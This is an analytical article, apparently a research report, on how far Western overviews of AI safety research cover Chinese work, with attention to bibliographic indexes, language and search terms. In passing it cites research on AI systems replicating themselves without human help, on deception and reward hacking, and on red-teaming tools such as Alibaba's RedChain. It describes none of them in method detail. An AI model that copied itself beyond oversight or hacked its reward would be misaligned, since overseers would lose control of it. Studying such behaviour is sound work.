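Concordia, a social enterprise based in Beijing, discloses in the 2024 edition that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It says that no government or political group funds it and that none of the paid work was related to the report.

Concordia assesses companies and labs that it also works with, so its conflict of interest is not only financial. It is a deputy chief expert on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. It wrote a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Lab, whose papers make up a large part of Concordia's count. In November 2026, it published another with Z.AI, the developer formerly known as Zhipu. That document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), lists eight contributors,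 five from Concordia and three from Z.AI.

It also has a stake in the growth figures. One of its main aims is to build up technical safety research in China, and it organised what it describes as the country's first fellowship programme on AI safety and alignment. A rising number of papers makes that effort look successful. The rise also supports Tse's argument, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, against the claim that America can neglect safety because China does.

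Concordia has, however, criticised its partners. In the 2024 edition, it pointed out that Shanghai AI Lab claimed to have reduced reward hacking in a model without showing how it measured the improvement. It also noted that Zhipu's chief scientist had talked about "superalignment", or aligning systems more capable than people, but that the company had published no research on it. In May 2026, its newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

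Readers can also check much of the count themselves, because Concordia links to its database of papers from the 2024 report. Anyone who suspects the total is too high can look for papers that don't belong. Omissions are harder to find, and so is any bias in Concordia's broader judgements, such as whether a company's safety work is improving.

### Other reports on China

The other main English-language sources describe institutions and events, so they offer no second count to compare with Concordia's. Concordia's newsletter, which had reached its 31st numbered issue by the end of October 2026, is the most useful for following developments during the year. Its coverage of a new policy typically includes the background, a summary and a discussion of the implications. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* does this for rules on AI companions. The newsletter also highlights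 individual research papers, so it is a better guide to their findings than a monthly total.

Concordia separately tracks tests of AI models. Its review of 2024, *AI Safety in China*, listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and identified at least three government-backed research institutions publishing benchmarks or evaluations for frontier risks. Concordia compared several Chinese bodies to the AI safety institutes other governments had set up, because the Chinese bodies did similar research, wrote standards or worked with foreign partners. Someone looking for a single Chinese safety institute in 2024 could easily have missed this work.

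China gained a closer counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace how prominent figures in Chinese AI created it. They consider its creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home and growing geopolitical tension. Their study is a better source on who has influence than Concordia's paper count.

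*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same authors in AI Frontiers, examines whether promises had led to action. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, companies renewed a set of safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join this second round. None of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The article is more positive about Shanghai AI Lab, which had published a plan for managing frontier risks and results from its own tests.

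## How much of this research appears in Western field overviews?

The best-known Western overviews don't report how many of their papers come from Chinese institutions. Automated counts such as ETO's do, but only for English-language work. For the other overviews, readers have to judge Chinese coverage from source lists, contributor lists and samples of the papers. Chinese scientists helped write the two main international reports. An annual review by a small Western team has much less on China, and two studies of selected institutions include no Chinese ones. In a sample of 161 entries from two overviews, every title was in English.

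### One entry for all of China

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* begins with the companies that build the largest models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have an entry that names their safety teams, critics and funders. These entries also list each company's safety research for the year, with 13 outputs for OpenAI, 14 for Google DeepMind and 21 for Anthropic. Chinese companies share a single entry with no list of outputs.

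Arb wrote in that entry that the companies "often don't attempt to be safe" and that they release their models' weights as soon as they finish post-training, the refinement after initial training. The entry then gives short notes on seven companies, mostly about how capable their models are. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, is nominally level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the notes touch on safety. MiniMax's M2 did fine on one very basic test with hostile prompts, and Zhipu's product director had been involved in an alignment group at MIT.

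Universities do most of China's safety research, but they get only one sentence, which says that academic work is growing and names no group or paper.

SemiAnalysis later found that few Chinese models had published safety results, which gives some support to Arb's criticism of the companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral also have short entries, with a few sentences each and no outputs listed. xAI's entry is longer but lists no outputs. Most of the review is organised by research topic, and papers by Chinese authors can appear in those sections.

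Still, the China entry leaves out Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 plan for managing frontier risks, which seems to belong there. Arb counted a similar document, an update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, among OpenAI's 13 outputs.

The entry is also a year old. The remark about releasing weights immediately no longer fits every company, because Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3 in autumn 2026. With a few exceptions, the review covers only the year to 30 November 2025, so it can't reflect the growth that Concordia measured in 2026. In the comments under the review, the team said it was considering real-time updates instead of annual ones.

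### How a paper gets into the Shallow Review

Arb describes its source list in the *Methodology*. The team collected:

- every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- all posts on the Alignment Forum, and all posts about AI on LessWrong
- links from four people who regularly compile safety research
- a year of Twitter posts, gathered ad hoc, and several conference and workshop pages.

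A language model filtered these links and sorted them by topic, and the team then went through the results by hand. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft, and Arb asked another 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best. Reviewers can notice that a paper is missing only if they have heard of it.

Arb reports in one statement that its review included about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and in another that the review has about 800 links and the file of candidates holds 3,300. Depending on which figures one pairs, Arb kept between 21% and 40% of what it collected. This rate covers all papers, and Arb gives no separate rate for Chinese ones.

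Arb states no rule about language, so a paper in Chinese is eligible in principle. But the search phrases and both forums are in English, so such a paper would probably have to come from one of the 120 researchers or from someone's links.

The review covers more than its stated scope. Arb says it ignores misuse, but the review includes many jailbreak studies and tests of whether models could help make biological or chemical weapons. Chinese researchers also publish on jailbreaks, so the scope could justify leaving out Chinese policy papers and standards, but not Chinese jailbreak papers.

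Arb warns, with good reason, that omission is weak evidence about relevance. The team found that its automated filtering had "systematic omissions", and it doesn't claim that the manual pass caught them all. It published the candidate links with its code, so anyone who notices a missing Chinese paper can check whether Arb never found it or found it and rejected it.

### A small sample of the lists

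None of the 81 entries in three topics of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has a title in Chinese, the test used here for whether an entry is Chinese-language. This gives a first idea of the languages the review covers. The three topics are unlearning, with 18 entries; biological and chemical weapons, with six; and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), with 57. Red-teaming is by far the largest of the review's 12 evaluation topics.

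The sample is small, and slightly smaller than it looks because two works appear twice in the red-teaming list. A work with an English title can also be written in another language, but few of these are probably in Chinese, since much of the list comes from arXiv and English forums.

Counting Chinese-affiliated papers is harder because Arb prints authors' names but not their institutions. Surnames are not a reliable guide to affiliation. Tan Zhi-Xuan, for example, who is listed under several topics, works at the National University of Singapore. Some of the names are also wrong. The review credits the same paper on "inoculation prompting" to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one list and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. A reader from AE Studio also pointed out that three of the company's outputs had correct links but invented titles. A reliable count would require opening each link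 and reading the affiliations on the paper.

Red-teaming would be the best topic to start with. Suppose 12% of eligible papers were Chinese-affiliated, which is China's share in ETO's broader English-language count, and Arb had picked papers without regard to country. The unlearning list would then contain about two Chinese-affiliated papers on average, with a 10% chance of containing none (0.88¹⁸), so a zero there could easily be luck. The red-teaming list would contain about seven, with a chance below 0.1% of containing none, so a zero there would be good evidence that the review under-represents China, at least on that topic.

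Some Chinese work is visible even without such a count. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* names 13 researchers under self-replication (tests of whether an AI system can copy itself without help), including Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his co-authors Jiarun Dai and Yihe Fan. It also lists Peking University among the funders of research on weapons tests, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China among the funders of research on deception. So Arb did find Chinese research and included it under the relevant topics, but didn't label it as Chinese or refer to it in the China entry.

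Concordia's figures allow a rough estimate of the review's coverage. If its count of around 36 papers for June 2025 was typical, there were about 430 in the year the review covers. Even if 80 of Arb's 800 links (10%) were Chinese-affiliated, the review would have covered at most about 19% of those papers. Concordia includes misuse and some other topics that Arb mostly leaves out, so the rate within Arb's own scope would probably be higher.

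### Studies that leave China out by design

Two Western overviews chose institutions before looking for papers. IAPS's *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It counts a paper if the company posted it on its website or the first author listed the company as an affiliation.

The team picked these three because they were "arguably the leading developers of advanced AI". It pointed to the size of their training runs, their citations and the quality of their chatbots. It thought Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google, all of them American, might also qualify on some of these grounds.

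Excluding Chinese companies from the study was defensible in September 2024, but it means the study can't be used to calculate a coverage rate for their papers. The study omits nothing within its stated scope, but its title refers to AI companies in general, and by that standard it leaves out China's entire AI industry.

The distinction matters because IAPS wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. It found no papers on multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of AI systems interacting, and suggested this work might progress slowly without outside support. A funder would also want to know whether anyone at Alibaba or Tencent was working on it. IAPS warns that its paper alone can't identify good funding opportunities.

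Chinese research nevertheless influenced the study's categories, even though no Chinese company could have a paper in them. IAPS drew the categories from seven main sources, including the alignment survey by Ji and colleagues, which has mostly Chinese-affiliated authors.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers more institutions but still no Chinese ones. It analyses 1,178 safety and reliability papers, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers come from five American companies or their subsidiaries, labelled "Corporate AI", and six American universities, labelled "Academic AI". These labels are easy to misread, because findings about "Academic AI" describe places like Stanford and MIT and may not hold for Tsinghua or Oxford.

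The dataset could still include Chinese-affiliated papers, even though no Chinese institution was on the list. Microsoft is one of the five companies, so papers from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing might be included. Papers led from an American university could also have co-authors in China.

Arb's *Methodology* lists the organisation cards on AISafety.com among related efforts to map the field. A card can help a newcomer discover a Chinese group, but it does not measure how much of the group's research Western readers see, because a university with one safety paper and a laboratory with 50 could each have one card.

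### A database search that recorded affiliations

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a more systematic method. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, for AI terms combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening titles and abstracts and reading the full texts, they kept 383.

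They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by AI safety, or were too specific to one application. The stated criteria did not include language. The search terms were in English but covered titles, abstracts and keywords, so a Chinese article with an English abstract could have matched if either index contained it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded author affiliations for every paper, but their article does not break them down by country. They planned to release the annotated list after peer review. With that list, someone could count the Chinese-affiliated papers in an afternoon, so their overview is the easiest to check.

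China's share could well be higher in this review than in the Shallow Review. The largest group of papers in this review deals with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data, and the review isn't limited to large general models. Chinese work on the robustness of small image classifiers, which Concordia leaves out, would be eligible. But this review also leaves out most preprints, which could lower the share, and nobody has published a count.

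The search also ended on 1 November 2023, when Concordia's monthly count was roughly a tenth of its April 2026 figure. China's share of the 383 papers, whatever it is, will therefore be a poor guide to its share now.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh used the review to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about preventing human extinction. She and Gyevnar want a more inclusive field, meaning one open to more topics and motivations. Their data could also show how geographically inclusive the field is.

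### Chinese contributors to the international reports

Coverage differs in reports that governments organise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Its scope, the emerging risks of general-purpose AI, is narrower than that of the first edition, which also covered bias, privacy and copyright. Some of the problems that CAICT emphasises are therefore now outside the report's scope.

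Singapore's government convened the other major report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Its lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, and it drew on a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI but not policy research. With so many Asian organisers, it is not strictly a Western overview, but it is a useful comparison because many of the same Western researchers worked on it.

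The table shows the number of names in each report's list of contributors. A person counts as Chinese-affiliated if the organisation printed beside their name has its headquarters in mainland China.

| Group | Total | Chinese-affiliated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: writers, excluding the chair | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| Bengio and colleagues: senior advisers | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| Bengio and colleagues: industry reviewers (companies) | 18 | 0 | 0% |
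| Casper and Mindermann: steering committee | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| Casper and Mindermann: other listed contributors | 94 | 14 | 15% |

The 14 contributors in the last row include people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as two from CAICT and four from Shanghai AI Lab. A Western compiler would struggle to cover these organisations from published papers alone, because companies don't publish everything they do. At a meeting, their staff can also point out what a draft has missed.

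Apart from China's nominee to the panel, the International AI Safety Report depends on very few people for its Chinese expertise. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia is in the writing group. All three also worked on the Singapore report. If they don't know about a piece of Chinese research, both reports could miss it.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the Chinese company Zhipu among its industry reviewers. The 2026 edition lists no Chinese company, although it adds Naver and LG AI Research from South Korea, and Digital Umuganda and Qhala from Africa. The list alone doesn't show whether Zhipu declined, was too busy or wasn't invited.

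### Contributors are not citations

A Chinese contributor can correct a mistake about Chinese policy or suggest a paper, but their name on the cover doesn't show that the writers cited Chinese research. Neither international report has a published count of its references by country or language.

In a sample of 80 consecutive references from the Singapore report (numbers 148 to 227), every title is in English, even though five of the 14 steering committee members have Chinese affiliations. This is not very surprising, because Chinese scientists who attend international meetings usually publish their best-known work in English and have little reason to recommend a Chinese-language paper that most other participants couldn't read.

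The report's drafting process also made it less likely to include new sources. Casper and Mindermann started with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities, then revised the draft in response to participants' comments. Papers that the earlier overviews had missed could be included only if someone brought them up.

One of the report's priorities is to develop tests that measure the safety of AI systems across many languages, but a team could do this without reading any non-English papers. A companion report on AI agents comes closer to Chinese sources, since it describes the governance of agents in China alongside the rules in the United States, Singapore and the European Union. That may bring Chinese policy documents to Western readers, but it isn't the same as covering Chinese-language research.

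At least two of the 80 sampled references are Chinese-affiliated, and Xudong Pan of Fudan is the first author of both. There may be more, since the reference list doesn't give affiliations and Pan is identifiable only because he also contributed to the report. In both papers, his team reported that AI systems could replicate themselves without human help. Arb also names Pan among the researchers under self-replication. Both papers are in English and on arXiv, so neither Arb nor the Singapore team needed to search in Chinese to find them.

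## What keeps research written in other languages out of view?

In August 2025, the Chinese *Journal of Computer Research and Development* published a 40-page survey of attacks on large language models and the privacy risks they create. Its English title is *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (2025). Arb's *Shallow review* covers the same year and lists dozens of papers on attacks, so the survey would have been worth considering. But it is in Chinese, it appeared in a journal that isn't on Arb's source list, and its title contains none of Arb's search phrases.

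Translation software could have given the Arb team a readable English version of the survey within minutes, but they would first have had to know that it existed.

### Where Chinese-language work appears

Researchers in China publish much of their work in English. *The anglicization of science in China* examined about 2.2 million publications from projects funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China and found that about 66% were in English and 34% in Chinese. The Chinese share was lower in the natural sciences and engineering and was falling in every field, so Chinese-language papers probably make up well under a third of China's AI safety research.

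The team found only a minor overlap between the Chinese and English publications, so ignoring the Chinese papers means missing research that mostly isn't available in English. When a Chinese and an English publication were very similar, the Chinese one had usually come out first.

Chinese technical work on frontier AI safety seems to be published in English more often than Chinese science as a whole. Two issues of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #20* and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, highlight or list 17 technical papers between them, all with English titles. Concordia's staff read Chinese, so a language barrier can't explain the lack of Chinese titles. The policy writing in the same newsletters does include work in Chinese. For example, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argued in a Chinese party journal that governments should treat existential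 risks from AI as a national security issue. Someone who compiles an overview without reading Chinese therefore probably misses more research on governance than on alignment.

Some technical papers still appear in Chinese journals. The *Survey on large language models alignment research* covers the data and training methods that developers use to align models with human values. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) published a long survey in an image-processing journal on the safety of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The *Journal of Computer Research and Development* had already devoted a special issue to large models and *anquan*, with an introduction titled *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), roughly "Large models, both good and evil".

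Several of these are surveys, which mostly report other people's results. Jin and Liu's article also drew almost entirely on foreign work. If that is typical, readers of overviews that leave out Chinese journal articles miss less new evidence than you would expect from the number of articles. But nobody seems to have checked how many of the articles report original experiments.

Most Chinese journal articles end up in CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), China's largest academic database. Xie reported in the *South China Morning Post* that CNKI claims to hold more than 280 million articles from 9,305 journals, over 90% of those published in mainland China. A research institute under the science ministry backs Wanfang Data, one of CNKI's main competitors. Authors can also post preprints on ChinaXiv, the Chinese counterpart of arXiv.

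Grey literature (reports, standards and company papers published outside journals) is harder to track because no single database collects it. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents. It divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats and ways to reduce them. It also proposes eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

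Alibaba and a state standards institute, CESI, published a seven-part report on language models in 2025, including a chapter on safety. Alibaba described a platform for simulating attacks on deployed models and a tool called RedChain, which generates attacks in several languages, in several media or over several rounds of conversation. It also explained how it screens users' questions and keeps a library of approved answers to common ones. Concordia considered such transparency rare for a major Chinese developer, but noted that the chapter mostly covered compliance with Chinese rules and didn't discuss catastrophic risks.

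Some official guidance reaches the public mainly through social media. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on its dangers. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the manual received more than a million views on the platform RedNote, and people forwarded a newspaper report on a related warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. A research overview loses little by omitting such advice, but the same platforms also carry announcements of technical reports, and a search of arXiv or Scopus won't find those announcements.

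The amount of English available varies a lot:

| Work | Type | Main English source |
|---|---|---|
| *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* | Journal article | Title and abstract |
| Jia and colleagues | Journal article | Title and abstract |
| TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* | Official guidance | Official English text |
| TC260's report on agents | Technical report | Concordia's summary |
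| Alibaba and CESI's chapter on safety | Company report | Concordia's summary |
| "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" | Public guidance | Brief mention by Concordia |

A compiler can learn from Concordia's summaries that a document exists and what it is about, but the summaries are too short to replace the document. The summary of Alibaba's chapter, for example, describes RedChain but gives no test results, so anyone who wanted to know how well it worked would have to read the Chinese text.

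### What the indexes contain

According to *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020), English documents made up 96% of Web of Science and 90% of Scopus, the two traditional indexes of research. Only 21% of the non-English documents in Scopus had a match in Web of Science, so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were right to search both for their review. Even together, the two indexes cover only a small part of what researchers publish in other languages.

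OpenAlex, a free index launched in 2022, is much broader. For *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024), Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues had 14 people check the language of articles, mostly from the full texts. They estimated that 68% of the articles in OpenAlex were in English, compared with 75% according to OpenAlex's own labels.

OpenAlex is missing most of China's journal literature. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang's records for 1,987 Chinese-language journals on Peking University Library's list of core titles. OpenAlex covered 734 of the journals (37%) and held 24% of the articles in those 734.

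The 24% figure for articles leaves out the journals that OpenAlex doesn't cover at all, so it needs to be multiplied by the share of journals covered. Chinese libraries classify computing under "industrial technology", where OpenAlex covered 34% of the journals and 27% of the articles in those journals. If researchers published 100 safety papers, spread evenly across core journals in this category, about 34 would be in journals that OpenAlex covers, and it would hold about nine of those 34. OpenAlex also links only 44% of its Chinese journal articles to an institution, so a count by country would include about four of the original 100.

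This estimate is rough. Computing journals may be better covered than the rest of the category, and Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex held some articles without their journal's identifying number, which would raise the total slightly. For recent papers, though, the true figure is probably lower. More than 94% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex came from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021, before most research on the safety of large language models was published.

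The decline began well before 2021. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found that China's output in OpenAlex rose to match the United States' by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016, while its output in Web of Science and Scopus grew steadily over the same years. They traced the difference to CNKI, which supplied 60% to 70% of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 and almost none by 2016. They suspect that CNKI had made it harder for foreign software to collect its records, but their evidence is circumstantial.

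When OpenAlex included a Chinese article, it usually recorded the wrong language. Every article that Zhang and colleagues examined came from a journal that publishes in Chinese, but OpenAlex labelled 92% of them as English, only 5% as Chinese, and a few as Danish or Vietnamese. Its software had assigned the language based on the title and abstract, which Chinese journals often print in English as well. ETO's rule of counting any article with an English abstract as English has the same effect, though ETO states the rule openly.

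The two kinds of index can list different languages even for the same papers. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared nearly six million records found in both Web of Science and OpenAlex. Chinese was the fifth most common language according to Web of Science, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the records as Chinese.

OpenAlex labeled many papers with the wrong language, so a search filtered for Chinese papers returned very few, and counts of English papers included many written in other languages. OpenAlex has since replaced its language detection and reports a dramatic improvement. Older studies that relied on the labels still contain the errors, and better labels don't help people find papers that OpenAlex never included.

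Researchers often follow citations, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did, to find papers that a weak index misses. This works badly for Chinese journals because OpenAlex has reference lists for only 7% of their articles. Zhang and colleagues partly blame the two Chinese agencies that register DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. The agencies don't collect abstracts or references, and they offer no easy way to download the data they do have.

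### Getting hold of the text

On 17 March 2023, the operator of CNKI, a Chinese journal portal, told foreign subscribers that it would suspend part of its service. It cited China's rules on sending data abroad, in force since September 2022, according to the South China Morning Post. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reported researchers' fears that the suspension would harm mutual understanding between China and the West.

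The suspension began on 1 April and covered dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. In the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), four library groups objected to the loss of the texts and asked CNKI to stop deleting index entries for the material it had removed. A compiler who can't open a paper needs its entry to know that it exists and to ask the author for a copy.

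Most of this material is available again. According to the University of Hong Kong Libraries' *Important Notice*, dissertations and proceedings returned on 1 July 2023 and the statistics on 1 April 2024. The *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) from East View, which distributes CNKI in North America and Britain, also showed them as restored by April 2024. Patents were still closed, as was CNKI's citation database, which could have supplied some of the references missing from OpenAlex.

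Journal articles stayed accessible at the University of Hong Kong throughout the suspension, although the librarians said in their statement that a copyright problem had already limited access to some journals. So the suspension can't explain why Western overviews contain so few Chinese journal articles. It may have hidden some student theses on AI safety for a few months.

Price is a more lasting obstacle. Xie reported that even the Chinese Academy of Sciences suspended its use of CNKI in 2022 because of rising fees. A large university library with a Chinese studies department may well subscribe, but a small team of reviewers probably doesn't. Readers don't always need CNKI, though. The journals that published the articles by Jia and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues offer the PDFs on their own websites.

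Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required a full English version of every paper; previously, an English abstract was enough. Authors can still submit in another language but must include a translation, which can be machine-generated if it is "faithful to the original paper". arXiv announced the change on 21 November 2025, according to Slator, which covers the translation industry.

arXiv requires a full English version of each paper because its volunteer moderators, who often check a submission in under a minute, can't judge a paper in a language they don't read (Feder, 2026, *Physics Today*). Feder reports that the announcement of this rule drew more than 45 opposing comments, a record for arXiv, many of them from French mathematicians. Some said they might stop using the server, and others offered to moderate papers in their own languages.

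arXiv's translation rule probably makes little difference to Chinese safety research. About 1% of arXiv's 24,000 monthly submissions were in languages other than English, or about 240 papers across all subjects. Chinese authors who wanted foreign readers were already writing in English, and those who wrote for Chinese journals had little need for arXiv. The rule could help a little, because a full English text gives search engines more to match. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says the rule is intended to encourage more foreign-language papers, since moderators can now assess them from the translation.

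According to *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, SSRN, a preprint server that social scientists and lawyers use heavily, has refused papers in languages other than English since 1 December 2025, even if they come with an English title and abstract. This is more likely to affect work on AI governance, where Chinese-language writing seems to be most common.

### Why "AI alignment" doesn't find 对齐

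A paper can be indexed and free to download but still not turn up in a search. An ordinary keyword search, like Arb's search of arXiv for "AI alignment", matches text, so "alignment" won't match 对齐 (*duiqi*), the usual Chinese term for it. "AI safety" also won't match 大模型安全, which means the safety or security of large models.

Even when a paper has an English title and abstract, a search can miss it because the English wording often differs from the search terms. The alignment survey's Chinese title is 大语言模型对齐研究综述, and the English version has "large language models alignment". A title search for the exact phrase "AI alignment" would miss it, even though that is its subject. A looser search for "align" near any AI term, like the one Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used, would catch it. A search for "behavior" might also fail, because one Chinese website that lists the survey prints the word as "behav-ior"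 in the English abstract, with a hyphen left over from a line break.

A further problem is that *anquan* (安全) can be translated as either "safety" or "security". The *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* uses "security", as do Jia and colleagues, whose English title translates 安全治理 as "Security Governance". Their journal printed the article in a group on cyberspace security, where few people looking for AI safety research would browse.

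Searching for the literal Chinese translation of an English phrase can also miss relevant papers. The literal equivalent of "AI alignment", 人工智能对齐, doesn't appear in the alignment survey's title, which mentions language models instead. Searching for 对齐 ("alignment") alone would find the survey, along with papers about lining up images or matching passages of text.

### Japanese, Korean and other languages

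Chinese is the largest case, but some other languages are even harder to find in the traditional indexes. Céspedes and colleagues compared each language's share of OpenAlex with its share of Web of Science, using the indexes' own language labels. The share in OpenAlex was 31 times as large for Japanese and 60 times as large for Korean, but only about four times as large for French and German. Indonesian made up more than 1% of OpenAlex but was almost absent from Web of Science. An overview based on Web of Science would therefore almost certainly miss a Korean-language safety paper, and would be somewhat less likely to miss a French one.

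The hand-checking also revealed large differences in how well OpenAlex labelled each language:

- OpenAlex had labelled an estimated 5.5 million Chinese articles, 4 million Russian ones and 3.6 million Korean ones as English.
- There were almost three times as many Russian articles as the labels indicated, and about twice as many Chinese ones.
- For French and German, the errors mostly ran the other way, with English papers labelled as French or German.
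- OpenAlex labelled Spanish and Portuguese correctly more than 90% of the time.

Céspedes and colleagues suggest that Spanish and Portuguese do well because Latin America's strong public research collections, such as SciELO and Redalyc, supply good records. If so, China's problem is partly one of infrastructure, since research published in a country's own language can still be easy to find if the country's databases share their records.

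Zheng and colleagues also looked beyond China, checking samples of papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English. Few of the South Korean and French papers were in another language, but many of the Indonesian ones were. These samples don't cover non-English papers that OpenAlex had labelled correctly or did not hold.

All of these figures cover research in general. There seems to be no equivalent of Concordia's count for AI safety papers in Japanese, Korean, Russian or any other language, so the number that an overview leaves out is unknown.

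Government bodies produce some of the work that is easiest to find. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published its guides to evaluation and red-teaming in both Japanese and English, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has published its guidance on generative AI models in both German and English. Such bodies have a reason to pay for translation because they want their foreign counterparts to read their work. A doctoral student who writes for a Korean-language journal has less money for translation and less reason to pay for it. A reader who sees only the official documents may therefore think that a country's safety research consists mostly of guidelines.

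### Research about other languages is usually in English

Researchers usually publish in English even when they study how models behave in other languages, as the TukaBench team did. Yong and colleagues surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 from the main conferences and workshops on language processing, which publish almost entirely in English. They found a growing gap between research on English and research on other languages. The Chinese surveys of alignment and multimodal safety were outside their scope because they came out in Chinese journals.

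Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that models are less capable and less safe in many languages than in the few that dominate the internet. This is a serious problem for people who use the affected languages, but it is separate from the problem of overlooked research, and hiring more translators to search Korean journals wouldn't fix it.

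Work of this kind can involve many people outside the West. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a red-teaming challenge that Singapore organised. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and they succeeded over 1,000 times. The organisers published their report in English, so an English search can find it.

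Xu Yuemei and colleagues at Beijing Foreign Studies University built a test in Chinese and English to study how language models represent China's "core socialist values". They then switched off individual neurons to see whether the models' support for a value changed. The paper's title is in English, so a compiler could find it without knowing Chinese.

### What machine translation has changed

Machine translation lets a compiler quickly turn a Chinese PDF into English that is good enough to decide whether the paper belongs in an overview. arXiv adopted its new rule partly because of the quality of free translation software. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, still advises authors to check the output, and Slashdot quotes him as calling AI translation "good but not good enough". For an overview, the main danger is a mistranslated key term, which could lead a reader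 to mistake a paper on AI safety for one on cybersecurity.

A translation can help people find a paper only if it exists before they search. ChinaXiv Translations' *Help & FAQ* describes software that collects new papers from ChinaXiv every day and translates them into English, so that readers can search the translations. Someone who searches for "alignment" there could find a paper that uses only the Chinese term, 对齐. But a search for "safety" could miss papers in which the software translated *anquan* as "security".

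ChinaXiv is also only one preprint server, and most Chinese journal articles are elsewhere. Doing the same for journals would require permission as well as software. arXiv's *Translations* page requires anyone posting a translation of someone else's paper to have the copyright holder's consent if the original is still under copyright. Someone compiling an overview can therefore translate a Chinese article to read it, but generally can't post the English version on arXiv for others to find.

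## Why are Chinese papers written in English missed too?

Language can't explain why Western overviews miss Chinese papers written in English. Many of these papers are on arXiv, where Western compilers can find them as easily as Western papers. *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a trip in July 2026, names eight Chinese papers on topics such as self-replication, deception and interpretability, all with English titles. The host also saw a talk on switching off the dangerous parts of a model, but he and his team could not find a paper on it in English or Chinese, so no overview could have listed it.

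Nobody has counted how many English papers from China the overviews miss. There is good evidence that compilers' methods favour people they already know, and that American scientists cite Chinese work less than its quality would predict. There is less evidence that vocabulary matters, and conference disputes probably explain very little so far.

### Known names and familiar forums

For its *Shallow review*, Arb collected every paper by about 120 chosen researchers. It could find other people's papers only through searches, forums, conference pages or someone's links. Arb therefore had fewer ways to find papers by a Chinese professor who isn't among the 120 than by a well-known Berkeley researcher who is.

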